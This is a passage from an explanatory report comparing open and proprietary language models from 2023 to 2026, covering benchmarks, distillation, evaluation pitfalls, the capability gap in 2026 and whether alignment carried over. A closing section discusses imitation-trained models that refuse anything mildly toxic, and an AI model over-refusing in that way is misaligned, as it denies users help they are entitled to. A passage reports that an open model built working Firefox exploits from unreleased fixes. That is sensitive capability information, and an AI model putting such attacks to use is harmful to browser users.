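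Other researchers tried the two models on different problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming contest problems and records when each appeared, so that models can be tested on problems newer than their training data. *Data Leakage in WizardCoder* (Hanchung Lee, 2023) reports results on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The *ParEval Leaderboard* (PSSG, University of Maryland, 2024) covers ordinary programs and parallel ones, which split work between processors. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, and several are for the second version of Phind's model.

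| Test | Phind 34B | WizardCoder 34B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 71.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 67.1 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, writing programs | 19.4 | – | 20.8 | 33.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, predicting a program's output | 26.9 | 28.4 | 33.9 | 44.3 |
| LeetCode, easy | – | 68 | 80 | 88 |
| LeetCode, medium | – | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| ParEval, ordinary programs | 65.6 | – | 76.0 | 76.1 |
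| ParEval, parallel programs | 32.1 | – | 39.6 | 37.8 |

GPT-4 beat both open models on every row. The open models scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on HumanEval+, so extra checks on the same problems did not expose a weakness. Their weakness showed on new problems, and GPT-3.5 led on all six remaining rows, though only narrowly on one.

Lee blamed WizardCoder's training procedure. The team rewrote its training exercises in rounds, and after each round it used the model's HumanEval score to decide whether to continue. This could inflate the score even if no test questions were copied, because the team was choosing training data that happened to suit HumanEval. Lee called this intentional data leakage. That seems too harsh for a step the developers described in their own paper, but the objection to the score is sound.

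The training had still improved WizardCoder's general coding ability. It solved 9% of the medium LeetCode problems, compared with 3% for Code Llama. Jain and colleagues found the same problem in many fine-tuned open models from other teams, which did much better on HumanEval+ than on easy contest problems. Base models and proprietary models did about equally well on both. A 1.3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was an extreme case, scoring 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy contest problems.

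### Three 7B models and MT-Bench

In the autumn of 2023, several groups fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small base model from the French company Mistral. The best-known results were OpenChat 3.5, Hugging Face's Zephyr, and UC Berkeley's Starling. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, all three scored close to GPT-3.5, and Starling scored higher than the March version of GPT-3.5.

The table compares these scores with the December Arena ratings from Chiang and colleagues. The MT-Bench and MMLU scores come from a February 2024 data file for the Arena's leaderboard, which the user gblazex posted in *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*. The last column shows the results of the rating formula.

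| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | Arena rating | Expected wins against GPT-3.5 (June version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8.39 | – | 1112 | – |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 7.94 | 70.0 | 1106 | 49% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 7.89 | – | 1105 | 49% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | – | 73.5 | 1102 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33B | 7.12 | 59.2 | 1093 | 47% |
| Starling 7B | 8.09 | 63.9 | 1083 | 46% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 7.81 | 64.3 | 1077 | 45% |
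| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 63.0 | 1069 | 44% |
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 61.4 | 1045 | 40% |

Starling beat the March version of GPT-3.5 by 0.15 points on MT-Bench but was 23 points below it on the Arena. MT-Bench also put the open models in the wrong order. Zephyr scored higher than Llama 2-Chat 70B and Vicuna-33B, but users rated it below both. Starling had by far the highest MT-Bench score of the open models in the table, but users preferred three of the others.

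Zephyr's training may be one reason. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of open models claimed to match ChatGPT, reports that Zephyr's developers used a distilled form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. "Distilled" means that another language model, instead of people, chose the better answer. A chatbot trained this way learns to give answers that a language model rates highly, which should help it more on a benchmark judged by GPT-4 than with users.

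A more modest claim, that these models had narrowed the gap, would have held up. Starling's expected share of 46% was higher than the 40% Vicuna-13B had reached in June with nearly twice as many parameters. On MMLU, however, all three models were still about six to nine points behind GPT-3.5.

### Tülu 2, Yi and Mixtral

The two highest-rated open models in December were Tülu 2 DPO 70B, a successor to Tülu built on Llama 2, and Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. Chiang and colleagues described them as "close to gpt-3.5 performance", which was, if anything, cautious. The models were seven and ten rating points below the June version of GPT-3.5, and with about 3,000 votes each, their ratings had a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Tülu 2 was one point below the March version.

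Yi-34B-Chat was also the first open model in the table to score higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Chen and colleagues also claimed that Yi surpassed GPT-4 by a significant margin on the second version of AlpacaEval, where Yi's win rate was 29.7% and GPT-4's was 23.6%. Without Dubois and colleagues' correction for length, that test favours long answers. On the Arena, Yi was 51 points below the June version of GPT-4 and 99 below the March version, so users would be expected to prefer Yi in about 43% of matches against the June version and 36% against the March version.

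Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B followed in December. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several blocks of weights but uses only some of them for each token, so it needs less computation than an ordinary model of the same size. The Decoder's *You can now test Mixtral 8x7b and Gemini Pro for free* reported the claim that Mixtral was about as good as GPT-3.5 and found the two tied on the Arena, with Mixtral slightly ahead of Google's proprietary Gemini Pro.

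Most benchmark results, like users' judgments, supported Mistral's claim. Mixtral scored 70.6 on MMLU, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0. On MT-Bench, Mixtral's 8.30 was just below the 8.39 and 8.32 of the two later versions of GPT-3.5. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages seven benchmarks with right answers, it scored 68.4 to GPT-3.5's 70.2. Mixtral did clearly worse at programming. It solved 11.4% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, while the March version of GPT-3.5 solved 20.8%, so programmers had good reason to stay with GPT-3.5.

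### A moving target

OpenAI kept the names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while changing the models behind them. LMSYS combined the votes for different versions of GPT-4 until late 2023. When Chiang and colleagues separated the votes, they found a larger difference between the versions than they had expected.

| Version | Arena rating, December 2023 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1201 | 8.96 |
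| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1153 | 9.18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1217 | 9.32 |

By these ratings, the March version of GPT-4 should beat its replacement about 57% of the time, although MT-Bench scored the replacement higher. Chiang and colleagues weren't sure that users preferred the old version, because the mix of visitors and prompts may have changed over the summer and the March version had never faced the open models that joined the site after June. They put the March version back on the Arena, and after 1,000 new votes its results were still strong.

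GPT-3.5's rating changed less, moving six points between March and June. Its November version then did noticeably worse with users, which the Arena team could not explain. An open model slightly behind the June version may therefore have matched the November one, which OpenAI was selling as its latest.

Whether Llama 2 matched GPT-3.5 on school mathematics depends on which published GPT-3.5 score is used. Llama 2 scored 56.8%, almost equal to the 57.1% that Touvron and colleagues took from OpenAI's report of March 2023. But a month before Llama 2 came out, Wang and colleagues, in their study of Tülu, had measured ChatGPT at 76.0% on the same benchmark, 19 points above Llama 2's score. The two groups prompted the models differently, so the higher score need not mean that ChatGPT had improved.

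A parity claim is therefore incomplete without the version of the proprietary model, the date of the test and how the tester prompted the model. Even a complete claim can be hard to check later, because a proprietary version is available only while its maker offers it, whereas anyone can download Llama 2 and test it again.

### When open models caught up

The date of parity depends on the subject and on whether parity is measured by votes or benchmarks, so the dates in the table are best estimates. The last column shows the time elapsed since Vicuna's March 2023 claim for GPT-3.5 and since LIMA's May 2023 claim for GPT-4.

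| Proprietary model | Evidence | First open model to match it | Release | Time since the first claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | User votes | Tülu 2 DPO 70B and Yi-34B-Chat | November 2023 | 8 months |
| GPT-3.5 | General benchmarks | Yi-34B-Chat on MMLU, then Mixtral 8x7B more broadly | November and December 2023 | 8 to 9 months |
| GPT-4, first version | User votes | Command R+ | April 2024 | 11 months |
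| GPT-4, first version | General benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 14 months |

Open models took longer to match GPT-3.5 at programming than the GPT-3.5 rows suggest. In Jain and colleagues' results, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a specialised model, scored 21.8% at writing programs, about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (20.8%) and the January 2024 version (22.6%). Among general assistants, Llama 3 70B was clearly ahead of GPT-3.5 at 26.0%, but not until spring 2024.

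Cohere released the weights of Command R+ on 4 April 2024, and LMSYS announced that month that the model matched the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in Arena votes. Llama 3 70B followed two weeks later. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) lists mid-2024 Arena ratings of 1206 for Llama 3 70B and 1186 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so users would be expected to prefer Llama 3 in about 53% of matches. Both open models still trailed GPT-4 in programming. Command R+ solved 21.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems and Llama 3 70B solved 26.0%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 33.9%.

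The same list gives reason not to read too much into votes. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 rated one point above the original GPT-4, and the 2.6-billion-parameter version rated ten points above the June version of GPT-3.5. The smaller model very likely knew less than GPT-3.5. By 2024 developers had evidently become very good at training small models to give answers that people like.

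The date for benchmarks is the least certain of the four. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that people's preferences between Meta's 405-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 were within the margin of error on nearly all capabilities, consistent with the standard benchmarks. Meta had withheld the prompts from the teams that built the model. The comparison used the January 2024 version of GPT-4, a successor to GPT-4 Turbo, which had already overtaken the original GPT-4 on both the Arena and MT-Bench. A model that equals the January 2024 version has very probably matched the original, but an open model may have done so somewhat earlier on particular benchmarks.

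By then GPT-4 was no longer the strongest proprietary model. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it solved 41.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, eight percentage points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Better base models or better tests?

The Berkeley team had predicted in May 2023 that better base models would do more for open assistants than more imitation data. In programming the later results support this well. Jain and colleagues tested three base models and an assistant made from each:

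| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Assistant | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 18.6 | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 26.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 13.9 | DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Code Llama 34B | 11.4 | Phind 34B, second version | 19.4 | 8.0 |

Three companies did the fine-tuning, and each gained between seven and eight points. Phind gained the most but still finished last because it had started from the weakest base model. The WizardLM team had a similar experience in January 2024, when it moved from Code Llama to DeepSeek's base model, which is about the same size, and its HumanEval+ score rose from 64.6% to 73.2%. In its announcement, the team now claimed a win over GPT-3.5 and no longer mentioned GPT-4, although its old claim about GPT-4 stayed further down the page.

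Fine-tuning made more of a difference to users' ratings. Llama 2-Chat 70B, WizardLM-70B and Tülu 2 DPO 70B shared a base model but had Arena ratings of 1069, 1096 and 1105. Fine-tuning alone therefore determined whether a Llama 2 model lost to GPT-3.5 or drew with it. Vicuna-33B, built on the older LLaMA, had come nearly as close to GPT-3.5 in users' ratings, despite its much lower MMLU score. Matching GPT-3.5's knowledge and programming required a strong base model, but a model built on a weaker one could come close in conversation.

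A claim about a model is more likely to last if it rests on a wider test. The claims for WizardCoder and Phind rested on 164 problems and Starling's on 80 questions, and all of them failed or shrank when other people tried different questions. Meta's study of Llama 2-Chat was far larger, and its result differed from the later Arena result by only seven percentage points. But a large number of comparisons is not enough, as OpenAssistant's 7,042 had shown in the spring. The range of requests matters at least as much, and Meta's result probably differed partly because its study left out code.

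Many narrower claims in the survey by Chen and colleagues also depended on which test the developers chose. Lemur-70B, a Llama 2 model with extra training on code, scored 59.7% to GPT-3.5's 41.8% on household tasks in a simulated text world, but 5.3% to GPT-3.5's 7.4% on a benchmark of website tasks.

The claims about Tülu 2, Yi and Mixtral held up because the models had strong base models and the evidence was broad. For each model, part of that evidence came from the Arena, whose operators had not built any of the three.

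## Imitation since 2023 and the gap in 2026

The Berkeley team concluded that imitation would not close the gap in ability and that better base models would help more, but it based these conclusions mostly on experiments with chat answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek instead tried imitation with long worked solutions from a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

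### DeepSeek's distilled models

Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) introduced an open reasoning model, R1, and several small models distilled from it. The method is the one the Alpaca team used, but because R1 is open, the small models don't imitate a proprietary assistant. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1 itself was fine-tuned on a set of about that size. To build that set, DeepSeek had a model generate candidate solutions, kept the best, and added data unrelated to reasoning.

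Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, independently tested two of the distilled models and the models DeepSeek had started from. Those were versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics. The scores are percentages of problems solved on AIME, a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

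| Test | 1.5B base | 1.5B distilled | 7B base | 7B with Alibaba's instruction tuning | 7B distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 52.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 39.0 |
| MATH500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 94.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.0 | 52.4 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| Minerva | 11.3 | 30.5 | 17.3 | 35.0 | 40.1 |

Distillation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 52.3%. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% and the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Distillation therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the small base model and its teacher, R1, although the two groups used different test set-ups. The gain was almost as large on the 2025 exam, which students sat after DeepSeek had released the models, so memorised questions cannot explain the result.

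Part of the gain came from allowing the distilled models longer outputs. Hochlehnert and colleagues let them produce up to 32,768 tokens but limited the Qwen mathematics models to 4,096 because of their design. The gain also varied by test. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the distilled 7B model scored only five points higher than the version that Alibaba had instruction-tuned in the ordinary way.

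These results, like Orca's scores, contradict the strong form of the Berkeley claim but fit the team's narrower findings about local imitation and very large datasets. DeepSeek's training set was large and focused heavily on the kind of problem in these tests.

### What a worked solution adds

Guanaco failed to factorise 1833. A chat answer might state only that 1833 = 3 × 13 × 47, and a model trained on that answer learns one fact at most. A worked solution also shows how to find the factors. The digits of 1833 add up to 15, so 3 divides it, which leaves 611. Neither 7 nor 11 divides 611, but 13 does, which leaves 47. Each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, and the same steps work on other numbers, so a model trained on the worked solution practises a reusable procedure.

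Solutions from reasoning models also show mistakes and how to recover from them. During training, DeepSeek's models learned to check their steps, go back and try another approach. R1 solved 61.8% of 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and averaged 711 tokens.

Writing more text is not enough by itself. When DeepSeek-AI took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each AIME 2024 problem, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Each attempt was made independently, so none could correct mistakes made in another.

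Worked solutions in mathematics are also easier to clean. A program can compare the final answer with the correct one and discard the solution if they differ. A right answer can still follow from bad reasoning, but the check removes many errors. Nobody had run such a check on the ChatGPT conversations in Vicuna's training data, and most of them would have had no single correct answer.

### A thousand solutions: s1 and LIMO

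Two projects in early 2025 tested how few worked solutions were needed for fine-tuning. The s1 project used 1,000, written by one of Google's Gemini models, and LIMO used 817. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model that had already been instruction-tuned, and both reported about 57% on AIME 2024. The s1 project reported that the model scored 27% before fine-tuning.

LIMO deliberately echoes LIMA in its name and its argument. It proposes that a modern base model already has the mathematical knowledge it needs, and that a few hundred good examples show it how to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. If so, s1 and LIMO support the Berkeley team's view of where ability comes from, even though the imitation worked.

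Results from a smaller model suggest that a thousand examples are far too few to get the full benefit. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, including one from s1.1, a later version of s1 that uses solutions from R1. Example counts for the larger sets are approximate.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
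|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |

The thousand solutions nearly tripled the AIME 2025 score, a large gain for so little data, but a million examples brought the same starting model to 41%. The sets differ in quality and subject as well as size, so the table does not isolate the effect of quantity. Still, "less is more" is a poor summary for small models. Unlike the Berkeley chatbots' ratings, the AIME scores did not level off early.

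The tests also hint that s1.1 had learned something new. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how often a model solved an AIME 2024 problem on one attempt and how often it did so at least once in ten. Fine-tuning on the thousand solutions raised the one-attempt score by 5.7 percentage points and the ten-attempt score by 13.5. If training had only made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve, the ten-attempt score should have barely moved. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained further with reinforcement learning, showed that pattern, gaining 9.0 points on one attempt and 0.2 on ten. However, the test has only 30 problems, so 13.5 points is about four problems.

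### How much the base model contributes

DeepSeek's two distilled models learned from the same teacher, but the larger scored 52.3% on AIME 2024 and the smaller scored 28.7%. That 24-point difference is bigger than the 17 points the smaller model gained from distillation. The Berkeley experiments had shown the same pattern.

However, most of R1's mathematical skill appeared after the base model was finished. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It gave the base model problems with known answers and rewarded correct results, without showing it any solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

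For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and the training method compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. A positive Aᵢ makes that answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Leaving out a second reward for correct formatting, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

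The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one recipe of this kind, SimpleRL-Zoo, raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 3.3% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had solved none of the problems before training, rose to 0.3%.

This kind of training improves factual knowledge much less. DeepSeek built R1 and an ordinary assistant, V3, on the same base model. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%, and on the Chinese version R1 scored four points lower than V3. Gudibande and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that later training adds little knowledge, but too pessimistic about reasoning.

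Two open models from 2026 cast more doubt on their advice to concentrate on base models. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced that in its GLM-5.3 "every gain comes from post-training" (all the training after the base model), as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) concluded that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used the same base as its predecessor and differed mainly because it had much more reinforcement learning. However, the predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Vicuna-13B. Post-training brought large gains to companies that already had very strong base models, and a team with a few hundred dollars in 2023 was not in that position.

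### Re-testing the claims of 2025

After R1, many small teams claimed to have improved on its distilled models with cheap reinforcement learning. Most of these claims relied on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The margin of error around a score of 50% is about 18 points, compared with 11 for Vicuna's 80 questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that chance and set-up could produce gains as large as those being announced. Rerunning a model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices, gave scores with standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Moving one model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to eight points. Teams also sampled different numbers of answers for each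 problem. DeepSeek averaged over 64, while the LIMO team used one.

The researchers then tested the models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. These are results for models that started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
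| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but the re-test showed no statistically significant improvement. FastCuRL's scores improved on the 2024 exam, but much of its advantage disappeared on the 2025 exam. Only DeepScaleR made clear gains across benchmarks.

In 2025, much as in 2023, teams announced results from a very small test, often without a margin of error, and the improvements shrank on newer questions, as WizardCoder's had. OpenThinker2 did far better than its predecessor on AIME but worse on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspected that its developers had chosen training data to suit the benchmarks in their announcement.

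Fine-tuning on worked solutions held up much better. Every model of this kind in the re-test beat its starting model on AIME 2025. Because the test has right answers, researchers could also expose weak claims more easily than in 2023, when they first had to establish how far to trust GPT-4's judgments.

The critics' conclusion also has limits. Hochlehnert and colleagues wrote that reliable and scalable recipes for reinforcement learning were still lacking. That fairly described what small teams had published for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but it would have been a bad forecast for the field, given R1-Zero's result on a much larger model and the gains Moonshot later reported from the same kind of training.

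### Accusations of copying

Developers of proprietary models came to treat distillation as a commercial threat. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to develop competing products. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

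DeepSeek responded that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some web pages in its training data contained them. Critics of the accusations pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves trained on other people's writing without asking.

If Anthropic's count is right, the three companies together collected 20 times as many examples as the 800,000 DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Judging by the effect of those 800,000, that is enough to matter. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they contributed to a model's ability, and R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek had another way to produce strong mathematical reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in attributing a rival's success to copying. Still, their complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation transfers little besides style.

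### How far behind open models are

In December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best public proprietary ones, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. The calculation is simple:

1. Take the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337.
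2. Find the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had that score or a higher one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached it on 1 September.
3. Count the days since then. There were 64 when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 by 3 December.

The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading open model from a US company, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

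The lag depends on release decisions as well as model ability. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, when the lag would have been 52 days, but didn't release the weights for another 12 days. Proprietary developers also keep some models private, as Raschka notes, so the gap between open models and the best model in existence may be larger.

A broad index can also put an open model further behind than a headline benchmark does. R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, on AIME 2024, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. Yet Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release. Counting back 130 days gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a weaker model than o1.

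Other estimates for 2026 are mostly longer:

| Source | Open models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | The best available each day | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, September | Open models in general | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
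| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of its index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months at release |

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its index. It calculated its two figures for January to May from the same data but treated uncertainty differently in each. For the first, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index, then counted an open model as level with an older proprietary one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright gives six months.

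The index scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and its GPT-5.5 from April 2026 (158.2). Epoch AI's lenient rule may also explain why it put the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at only three months, although Arena voters had preferred the original GPT-4 to every open model for about a year.

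Epoch AI says its estimate may be too short for two reasons. Proprietary developers do not release all their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. A small experiment also suggests a larger gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting research articles. None met its standards reliably, but the best proprietary models did well on defined tasks such as coding, while open models struggled even with those.

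Two indexes from the same firm can also rank a model differently. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored 55 on an Artificial Analysis rating in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The firm's Progress Index put it level with Fable 5.1.

### The gap in cybersecurity

The estimate of six to seven months comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading proprietary models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

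The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two slightly older open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was wider, at six to ten months, through most of 2025. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest proprietary US models.

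Cybersecurity scores may soon become a weaker measure of what open developers can build. Maier describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so a long lag on such a test could partly reflect caution.

A lag in months also doesn't show whether an open model is good enough for a particular purpose. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment with GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the frontier. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

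## Whether alignment carried over: few examples, refusals and truthfulness

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show what an open model can do. Whether a model will write such an attack for anyone who asks depends on its alignment, and a model could match ChatGPT in ability without behaving as well. The parity claims of 2023 rarely separated ability from alignment. They relied mostly on raters judging which answer was better, and raters tend to mark down refusals, so a model could gain votes by complying with a request that ChatGPT declined.

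The word "alignment" added to the confusion. Zhou and colleagues used it in LIMA's full title, *Less Is More for Alignment*, mostly to mean teaching a base model to answer users well. In AI safety, it usually means that a system acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by writing that a model is "adapted" to a task.

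### From a preference study to a hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues' central idea, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the first stage of training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a helpful reply. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning mainly teaches it to produce the helpful reply.

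The LIMA paper took its model's results against GPT-4 and the other assistants as strong support for the hypothesis, because the model had competed with the state of the art after being fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

LIMA could have done just as well in the preference study even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that fine-tuning can teach both style and skill, that style takes a thousand examples and skill takes a million, and that raters mostly notice style. Raters would then score LIMA just as highly, even though it lacked skills that more examples could have taught it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring skill directly and checking whether it keeps rising as the training set grows.

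Zhou and colleagues did vary the amount of data, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model's score, while filtering the answers for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. But ChatGPT assigned the scores, grading helpfulness, and those grades could miss a difference in skill for the same reason. The 30 dialogues added to LIMA's training data are better evidence. They raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%, and 30 examples can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch.

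### Toxicity, refusals and truthful answers

Imitation passed on some of ChatGPT's good behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that can lead a model into toxic text, and used a program to rate the output. The more ChatGPT answers a model had trained on, the less toxic its output became, because it learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. Toxicity fell even though the same training data had left accuracy flat or lowered it on most benchmarks.

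Wang and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on the models in their Tülu study. ToxiGen prompts a model to produce toxic text about various groups of people. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and an answer counts only if it is both true and informative. These are some of the results for 13-billion-parameter models, with OpenAI's models for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Toxic output (lower is better) | Truthful and informative answers |
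|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA) | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| Alpaca's data | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| Tülu's mixture | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| *ChatGPT* | 27.7% | 75.2% |
| *GPT-4* | 10.6% | 82.3% |

Tülu's toxicity score of 0.1% does not mean it was better aligned than ChatGPT, because a model that refused every request would score zero. Wang and colleagues suspected that models trained on GPT outputs had learned to refuse anything even moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusals against helpfulness. On TruthfulQA, where an evasive answer earns nothing, ChatGPT scored far higher.

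The choice of imitation data also mattered. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model too, but a LLaMA model trained on them still produced toxic text more than half the time. The Alpaca data consisted of everyday requests, so it probably contained few refusals for the model to imitate.

Wang and colleagues reported that truthfulness did not improve with model size. Larger models gave more correct facts, but they also hedged and declined to answer more often. The result varied with the training data. Between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, Tülu's score fell from 44.6% to 41.6%, but the score of the model trained on ShareGPT conversations rose from 45.3% to 60.0%.

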